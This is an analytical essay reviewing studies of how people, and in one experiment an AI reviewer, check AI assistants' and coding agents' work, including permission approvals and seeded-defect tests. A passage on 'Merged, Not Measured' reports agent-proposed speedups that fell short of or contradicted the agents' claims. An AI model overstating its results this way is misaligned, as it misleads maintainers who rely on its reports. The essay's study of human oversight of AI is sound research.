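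Finding out the error rate is expensive too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applied a standard statistical rule to this problem. To be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below some threshold, a user needs an unbroken run of correct outputs about three divided by that threshold. For the analyst that means 89 memos, all checked and all correct, and a check that finds only half the errors isn't good enough to establish that they are. (The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.)

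Lijo's main model lets the user decide how long to check, where the sum above allows only a full check or none. If a draft contains an error, the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A user who keeps checking finds that each further minute is worth less, because the draft is more likely to be sound. She should stop when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to

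*p*\* = κ / (*L* − *R*),

where *R* is the time a repair takes. The best checking time is therefore κ ln(*p*/*p*\*), and if *p* is already below *p*\* she should not check at all.

With κ = 5 minutes, *R* = 10 and *L* = 600, *p*\* is about 0.85 percent. If the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, the user should check each draft for about 12 minutes. At an error rate of 2 percent, 4 minutes is enough. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of the drafts she passes on still contain errors, because she stops checking when the remaining risk falls to *p*\*. In this model, a more accurate assistant saves the user time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below *p*\*.

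The model also estimates the loss from misplaced trust. Suppose that the assistant errs more than 8.5 percent of the time and the user believes it errs a tenth as often as it does. She spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra errors leave her 33.5 minutes worse off overall. If she instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, she is only 7 minutes worse off. So a user who does not know the error rate should lean towards checking, at least where missing an error is far worse than spending time on a check.

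### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of this theory on AI reviewers, with no human participants, and stated that the results are not direct evidence about people. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from the financial filings of three companies. Some briefs contained a *seeded error*, a mistake planted to test whether the reviewer catches it. The model could look up the true figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs were wrong.

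When the instructions stated the true error rate, the model nearly always checked either all nine figures or none. At 2 percent it checked none in three out of four reviews, and at 10 percent or more it always checked all nine. Lijo's formula predicts that the amount of checking changes gradually with the error rate. The model's behaviour was closer to the analyst's choice between a full check and none, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the seeded errors.

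Lijo then told the model that 3 percent of the drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30 percent. The model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to an expected loss of 135 minutes. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3 percent rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

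The experiment does not explain why people stop checking, because a model that does the arithmetic in its instructions is only following them. It does show how much damage a wrong error rate can do to a reviewer that acts on it. Skitka's students, by contrast, thought their aid was less reliable than it was and relied on it anyway, so a more accurate figure would have given them less reason to check. The model also corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed the mistake, and people do not catch errors that dependably.

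### Why rare errors get past people who look

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task that resembled airport baggage screening, in which participants searched cluttered pictures for a tool. Participants missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures in which they found nothing.

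*Signal detection theory* explains part of this. It separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence she needs before acting. To a reader checking an assistant's outputs, wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. Her sensitivity, *d*′, is the difference between the average suspicion for wrong and correct outputs, divided by the standard deviation the two groups share. She treats an output as wrong when her suspicion passes a cut-off, called the *criterion*. Moving the criterion doesn't change her sensitivity. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

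The best criterion depends on how common errors are. The reader should call an output wrong only if her impression is more typical of wrong outputs than of correct ones by a factor of at least

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If errors are rare, most outputs that look a little suspicious are correct, so she should demand stronger evidence. When the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, her catch rate at the best criterion is

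Φ(*d*′/2 − ln β / *d*′),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. The table uses *d*′ = 1.5 and makes a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Correct outputs treated as wrong | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 78% | 6 |
| 10% | 79% | 25% | 21 |
| 5% | 63% | 12% | 19 |
| 2% | 38% | 4% | 12 |

The reader in the last row misses most of the errors, even though she examines every output, is as able as the reader in the first row, and weighs the consequences of mistakes correctly. The reader in the first row catches 99 percent of the errors but also rejects more than three quarters of the correct outputs.

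Wolfe's searchers had a second criterion, for when to stop looking. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later found that the rarity of targets affects both this criterion and the decision about each object. Their percentages can't be assumed to apply to people reading legal briefs or computer code, who can look things up and often know which passages are risky. But the argument about the criterion requires only that impressions are uncertain and errors are rare, as is the case for readers of AI output.

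The analyst assumed that a check finds half of the errors however rare they are. If a check finds only 38 percent of them when they are rare, the break-even rate rises from 3.3 to 4.4 percent, even before she counts the time wasted on false alarms. As the assistant improves, she has more reason to stop checking, because there are fewer errors to find and each check is less likely to find them.

### What users of a coding agent approve

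The most extensive recent figures on people come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before each action by default. Users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans.

The 97 percent approval rate for commands is not by itself evidence of complacency, because an attentive user would also approve practically all of them if practically all were safe. Users of the same product resisted plans much more than commands, but people may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they have found a mistake in it.

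Anthropic also commissioned a more informative test, with seeded errors. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a coding environment. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

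A cautious criterion is unlikely to explain so many misses, since the commands were not borderline. Most of the testers had probably stopped reading the requests. The decline over the session fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people gradually pay less attention when nothing goes wrong. However, people whose sessions ran to 50 requests may have differed from the other testers in other ways. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

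*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) includes an earlier Anthropic analysis of usage logs that followed users as they gained experience. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, an online reference on AI, newcomers let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

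Experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something seems wrong, which looks like the change from controller to supervisor that Bainbridge worried about. Anthropic interpreted the trend as users steadily gaining trust, but acknowledged that some of it may only reflect people changing a default setting to suit themselves, according to The Greek Courier's copy. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer of them.

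The higher interruption rate is similarly ambiguous. Users who no longer approve each action can't object by refusing permission, so some of their objections now appear as interruptions instead. Users also interrupt in response to what they notice, so the logs record each time they stopped the agent but not the wrong actions they saw and let continue.

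## How a ready, well-worded answer replaces doubt

People tend to check an answer when something makes them hesitate, and difficulty often does. A reader who has to reread a sentence may wonder whether it makes sense, and someone who cannot answer a question learns that she doesn't know. An AI assistant removes much of this difficulty because its sentences are easy to read and it answers almost any question.

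### Ease of reading and belief

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999) that *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in information, affects what people believe. They gave 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out well, such as blue, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow. The students judged the more legible statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true.

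The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at about half a standard deviation. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) notes that psychologists have studied repetition much more than legibility. Neither result measures how much a well-written paragraph sways its reader.

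*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) gives the usual explanation for why claims that are easy to process seem more believable. A claim can be easy to process for a reason related to its truth, such as a coherent argument, or for an unrelated one, such as repetition or the colour of the print. People notice the ease more than its cause, so they give the claim credit in both cases.

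This is not a foolish habit. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010), Reber and Christian Unkelbach used Bayes' theorem to argue that fluency is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. Applied to a statement that reads smoothly, the theorem gives

odds that it is true = prior odds × P(smooth | true) / P(smooth | false).

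Suppose that among human writers 80 percent of true statements read smoothly but only 40 percent of false ones do, because people who don't know a subject tend to write about it badly. (These numbers are invented.) A true statement is then twice as likely to read smoothly as a false one. If 5 percent of all statements are false, smooth wording raises the odds of truth from 19:1 to 38:1, so only 2.6 percent of smooth statements are false. If a language model has the same 5 percent error rate but writes true and false statements equally well, 5 percent of its smooth statements are false. A reader who judges its wording like a human writer's will estimate 2.6 percent. The analyst in the earlier example should check her memos when more than 3.3 percent are wrong, so this mistake alone would make her skip a check worth making.

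### Good writing as evidence of competence

Writing well about a subject used to take knowledge and effort, so employers paid attention to application letters. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, where an employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes. Before language models, employers there would pay more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carry no information about ability, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

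The loss may be smaller where evaluators have other evidence to judge by. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, which Columbia Business School summarised in 2025, generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 percent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The study analysed 2.1 million preprints and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which ones a language model had helped to write. It measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication as a rough measure of quality. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same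 pattern.

A high score on this measure means that a text is harder to read, so the finding applies to prose that looks scholarly, not to prose that is easy to read. The detection method is imperfect, the data end in June 2024, and weak researchers may have used the tools more. But whatever the cause, an editor who still treats elaborate prose as a sign of careful work will misjudge many AI-assisted papers.

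Ordinary readers do not seem to do better. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people rated the truth of fluent passages without any label or other aid. They gave invented content an average of 6.28 and correct content 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. A study of this size could miss a modest ability to tell them apart, though the invented content had the higher average. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions passed through a long chain of language models. Readers found these versions more credible, whether the original had been cautious or assertive. Their intentions to act on the text changed less than their opinion of it.

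Knowing that a machine wrote something may not cancel the effect of good wording, since readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) still credited abstracts they took to be machine-written with clarity and thoroughness. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) raises the possibility that readers of translations could learn to ignore good wording once everything is well worded. The employers on Freelancer.com apparently did learn to do this. But they could compare dozens of applications and later see how the worker performed, while someone who asks an assistant a question usually gets one answer and may never find out whether it was right.

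### Six questions about films

An answer can also replace doubt simply because it is available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to measure how often this happens. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would make up an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, almost always answered wrongly.

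In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used stored wrong answers instead, and the rates were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it. In the remaining three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question.

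| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(Marcoccia and colleagues number the first two experiments 1a and 1b.)

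Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28 percent they got right. People with AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10 percent right. Putting money at stake narrowed the gap in confidence slightly, with people without AI averaging 37.7 and people with AI averaging 73.5.

Money also made people consult the AI less (on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 in Experiment 3, for example) and get more answers right. It raised the rate of "I don't know" among AI users by about 6 percentage points in Experiments 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the payment, but had no detectable effect in Experiment 2, where people read the rule once. The researchers had predicted that AI would make money less effective at getting people to decline to answer, but it did not. Even so,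 under the payment rule, paid participants with AI in Experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

Some of the fall in "I don't know" answers is harmless, since people may as well guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty. The coders also counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the people who seemed to be suspending judgement may just not have bothered to answer. The drop in correct answers is more worrying, because it means people missed questions they would otherwise have got right. The marking may exaggerate that drop a little. The scheme accepted "a car" for a question about which vehicle a character drives, so a vague guess could score while a copied "Fiat 500" presumably did not.

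Participants had no way of knowing the advice was wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that its being wrong means following it can't have been sensible delegation. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the vehicle question but often got the others right, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer. Because the advice was wrong by design, the study shows how people behave when an assistant is wrong, but it can't show the net effect of ordinary use, in which many people who would have said "I don't know" get a correct answer instead. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

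The experiments also don't show how much the wording mattered. People may have trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer because one was available, or doubted the answer less because it was well worded. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answers, but badly written.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the AI was right, so they could estimate gains as well as losses. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as with a calculator.

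The questions came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. In the first study, 359 people answered seven questions, and about two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

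People opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. Those who did followed the AI 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong, so they caught about 20 percent of its wrong answers. People without AI got 45.8 percent of the questions right. People with AI got 71.0 percent right when the AI was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong.

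If people relied on the AI in the same way whatever its record, access to it would raise their average score whenever it was right more than (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or 36 percent, of the time. Most current assistants would be right much more often than that on questions like these. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better judge can be the best policy.

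The term "surrender" implies more than the study measured. Shaw and Nave recorded which answers people gave, so someone who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. The wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach unaided, so some participants would have made the same mistake anyway. Wharton Executive Education (2026) also reports the claim that AI is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation, but three experiments with seven trick questions can't establish that.

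### What people do and what they report

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which uses "fluency" to mean skill in working with AI, looked for signs of checking in real use. A language model classified 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, noting whether users did things like clarify their goal or question the reasoning. In 12.3 percent of the conversations, Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

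People may question polished work less because it looks finished. Anthropic offers two other explanations, that accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing an interface, and that people may test artifacts outside the chat. The second seems likely for code, which people can run. The differences are modest and only correlational, so they are weak evidence that polish makes people check less. Anthropic also found that users who kept refining an answer were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning as those who did not. But questioning an answer itself continues the conversation, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people more critical.

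The logs record what people typed. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their thinking on a total of 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. According to Lee and colleagues, the thinking that remained had shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's response into the work and overseeing the task.

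Self-reports like these can show what people believe they do, but workers can't report errors they didn't notice, and they may remember a quick read as a careful check. The survey therefore can't show whether the people who reported more critical thinking caught more errors.

### How people judge their own work with AI

People who overlook an assistant's errors will tend to overrate the work they do with it. Fernandes and colleagues tested this in two studies, with 246 and 452 people, using logic problems from the US law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses the results, in which scores rose by about 3 points with AI, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

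Not all of this is due to AI, since people are often overconfident without it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people working alone rated their confidence at 65.3 percent and got 45.8 percent right, a gap of about 20 points. With AI, their confidence was 77.0 percent and their accuracy averaged about 51 percent, so the gap grew to about 26 points.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment, found no such distortion. Its 704 participants predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. People who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions on average, and people who had worked without AI by 0.93, but the differences between the experiment's five groups were not statistically significant. The assistant also made no significant difference to how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong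 ones. These participants were predicting a later test score, while those in the law school study were judging work they had just done with AI. AI may distort judgements of shared work more than judgements of one's own ability.

People also misjudge how they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used it on simple tasks significantly more often than people predicted, and found no evidence that it saved them time or effort.

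### What brings the doubt back

Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, gives the best evidence that checking can recover. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the AI, this raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, though they still followed more than half. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8 percent instead of 12.4. Calculated from these percentages, their sensitivity (*d*′), or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. The study doesn't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback, which few people get in daily work.

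In the first study, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. In the second, intelligence made no significant difference but trust still did. These results are not evidence about expertise in a subject. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that novices are especially prone to accept fluent answers without checking them, but its focus on negative effects favors studies that found them.

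Lee and colleagues linked self-confidence to critical thinking, which suggests that people check more when they feel able to judge the answer. That feeling is only useful if it is accurate, and programmers can be confident in code whose defects they have missed. If an assistant worded its doubtful answers differently from its reliable ones, the wording might again help people judge which answers to trust.

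People also do worse when they doubt too much. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) reports a Milan-led study which found that people use good advice less than they could. The same was true of Shaw and Nave's participants. When the AI had the right answer, those who asked for it nearly always took it, but they didn't ask on almost half of the questions, so they got only 71 percent right.

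## Where a check of an agent's work goes wrong

People who check an assistant's work can still miss its errors, because many checks would give the same result with or without the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens, using a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes the researchers had prepared.

The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. Some described long exchanges with an agent in which they cared only whether the end result worked. One did not go through much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". Checking only then would miss any error that leaves the result appearing to work.

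### Six tasks and a passing test

The main study had 36 participants. Six rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, the agent wrote a function from a written brief, and the participant could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of hidden tests before the participant could submit it. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functionality.

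In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one of the three tasks. For another, its code passed the hidden tests but had a silent defect that broke a requirement. The code for the remaining task failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways:

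- *Perceived oversight* is how people rate themselves. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, returning to the brief or running a test.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the seeded error.

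### What happened to 71 silent defects

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39 percent. The table shows what happened to these cases at each stage of a check.

| Stage reached | Cases | What stopped some of them here |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the hidden tests alone |
| Made some further check | 65 | 23 made only a general check |
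| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 examined a risk unrelated to the defect |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

In the other two cases, participants fixed the defect by reading and editing the code, although the paper's diagram shows one of these fixes as the result of a general check. If defects that participants recognised but failed to repair also count as caught, the catch rate is 32 out of 71, or 45 percent.

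Very few participants skipped checking altogether. In more than half of the 43 failures, the participant checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to check its own solution. One participant ran the supplied tests and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". When participants examined a risk specific to the task, they fixed the defect 65 percent of the time.

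People at work may well skip checks more often than these participants, who knew that researchers were recording them. The table also depends on how the researchers classified each prompt and test. A second coder agreed with the first on 75 percent of a sample.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about equally often, in about 92 percent of cases in the first round and 91 percent in the second. But when they had produced evidence that revealed a defect, they recognised it more often in the second round, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15. Seeing their earlier results may have helped. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, and the study can't separate the two effects.

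### A test that cannot find the defect

One task was to use a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations to calculate what each member of a club owed. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, instead of subtracting them. The amounts below are invented.

| Test input | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
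| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

A test can expose a defect only if the correct program and the faulty one give different results for its input. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible because the brief mentions cancellations, but both programs ignore cancelled charges, so the test passes. The refund test exposes the defect, but the program displays $50 without any error message, and the person has to realise that the answer should be zero.

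A participant could think of the refund test by going through the requirements and looking for any that hadn't been tested yet. One participant did this on a task that required the program to ignore the difference between upper and lower case. The supplied example never mixed the two, so the participant tried a mixed-case input, and the code failed.

The silent defects differed greatly in how often people fixed them.

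| Task | Silent defect | Input that reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their other classes | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings for one machine, out of time order | 4 of 12 |
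| Build a queue from a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | A member's earlier request appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring case | Separates them again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Calculate members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The overall 39 percent is an average over six very different defects, and another six could have given a very different result. Participants' average confidence varied little by comparison, from 3.83 to 4.50 across the tasks.

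### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. Learning the results of their first three solutions did not significantly lower their confidence.

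Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, at least when comparing the same person's ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the rating afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code and testing it again, so the difference in time spent looking for the defect was smaller. More time also did not guarantee success, since participants spent longer on the class times than on the bills (an average of 8.7 minutes, compared with 6.1) but fixed far fewer of the defects in the class times.

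The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and typing, but only typing reliably distinguished success from failure. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading or thinking during that time, which would appear as inactivity in a keystroke log.

Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Both results make sense if finding a defect depends on knowing how such code can go wrong, which people do not necessarily learn by having an agent write it.

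### Judging the tests themselves

An agent can write both code and tests, but then someone has to judge the tests. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, with an assertion that a language model had written for each function. An *assertion* is a line of code that states something that must be true, in this case about a function's result. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct, assuming the function was correct.

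Participants recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Catching 49 percent of the incorrect assertions while wrongly flagging 26 percent of the correct ones gives a low sensitivity (*d*′ of about 0.6). About half of the assertions were wrong, so the rarity of errors cannot explain the misses. Participants took 123 seconds on average to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

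The largest gap was for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. When the assertion was correct, 92 percent of participants judged it correctly, but only 10 percent did when it was wrong. The wrong assertion fails if the first list contains a shared number twice, but it passes on both examples in the function's documentation. One example contains a repeated number, though in the second list, where it makes no difference. As with the cancelled charge, someone could work through these examples carefully and still find nothing wrong.

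Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five functions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an input on which it failed. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming a suspicion they already had. So a reader without an initial suspicion may never try the input that would reveal the error.

Plain-language comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Comments that left out some of an assertion's requirements made people less accurate than exact comments did. They also raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no comment.

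Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience or Python skill predicted accuracy. This seems to conflict with the result from Dissanayake and colleagues, possibly because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to repair the defect as well as notice it, and skill probably helps with repairs. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that does not mean readers are any better at spotting the ones that remain.

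### How developers check agents at work

Professional developers have reasons for using some of the same weak checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for an agent in advance, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work.

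During review, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations, expecting problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. But a month may not be long enough to learn what wrong code looks like in a new language.

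Checking an agent's code is also more work than it may seem. Developers found the code harder to read than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to this workload, not as laziness. That view is reasonable for prototypes, which the developers did check less. One developer who worked on larger systems read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked.

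Another developer thought that people could treat the code as a "complete black box" if they took full responsibility for the tests. But the programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues accepted about half of the wrong assertions, which is a problem for this idea. The interviews are limited evidence about long jobs, because these developers mostly gave agents small tasks that took about a minute or less.

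In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined changes that agents had proposed to make public software faster. Many came with tests that could not show whether the software had become faster. An ordinary test of correctness cannot show this, because the slow and fast versions should give the same output. The researchers re-ran 30 changes, each of which included a change to a test and had been accepted by the project's maintainers. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the researchers' criterion, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover.

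Across all 1,262 such proposals, maintainers were no more likely to accept a change that came with tests, but they were more likely to accept a change from an agent with a good record in that project. A good record is some evidence that the agent's next change will work, but maintainers can't tell from the record alone whether it does.

### What a visible failure does next

A visible failure gives people a reason to look harder at the agent's next output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful for a short time and that one success may have been enough to undo this. That would fit the theory of complacency, in which each uneventful stretch makes people check less.

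The evidence for this is weak. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers themselves call the result suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but having seen a failure had no overall effect. Participants fixed 39 percent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40 percent of those that came after it (or 37 percent, going by the counts for the two groups).

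If the extra care had simply worn off, the success rate should have returned to about 39 percent, but it was 9 percent. Most of the difference comes from how badly the six people did, since the rate immediately after a failure was only 11 points above the rate before one. Perhaps a success that follows a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, but with so few participants, chance is at least as good an explanation. The 39 percent baseline is also imperfect, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

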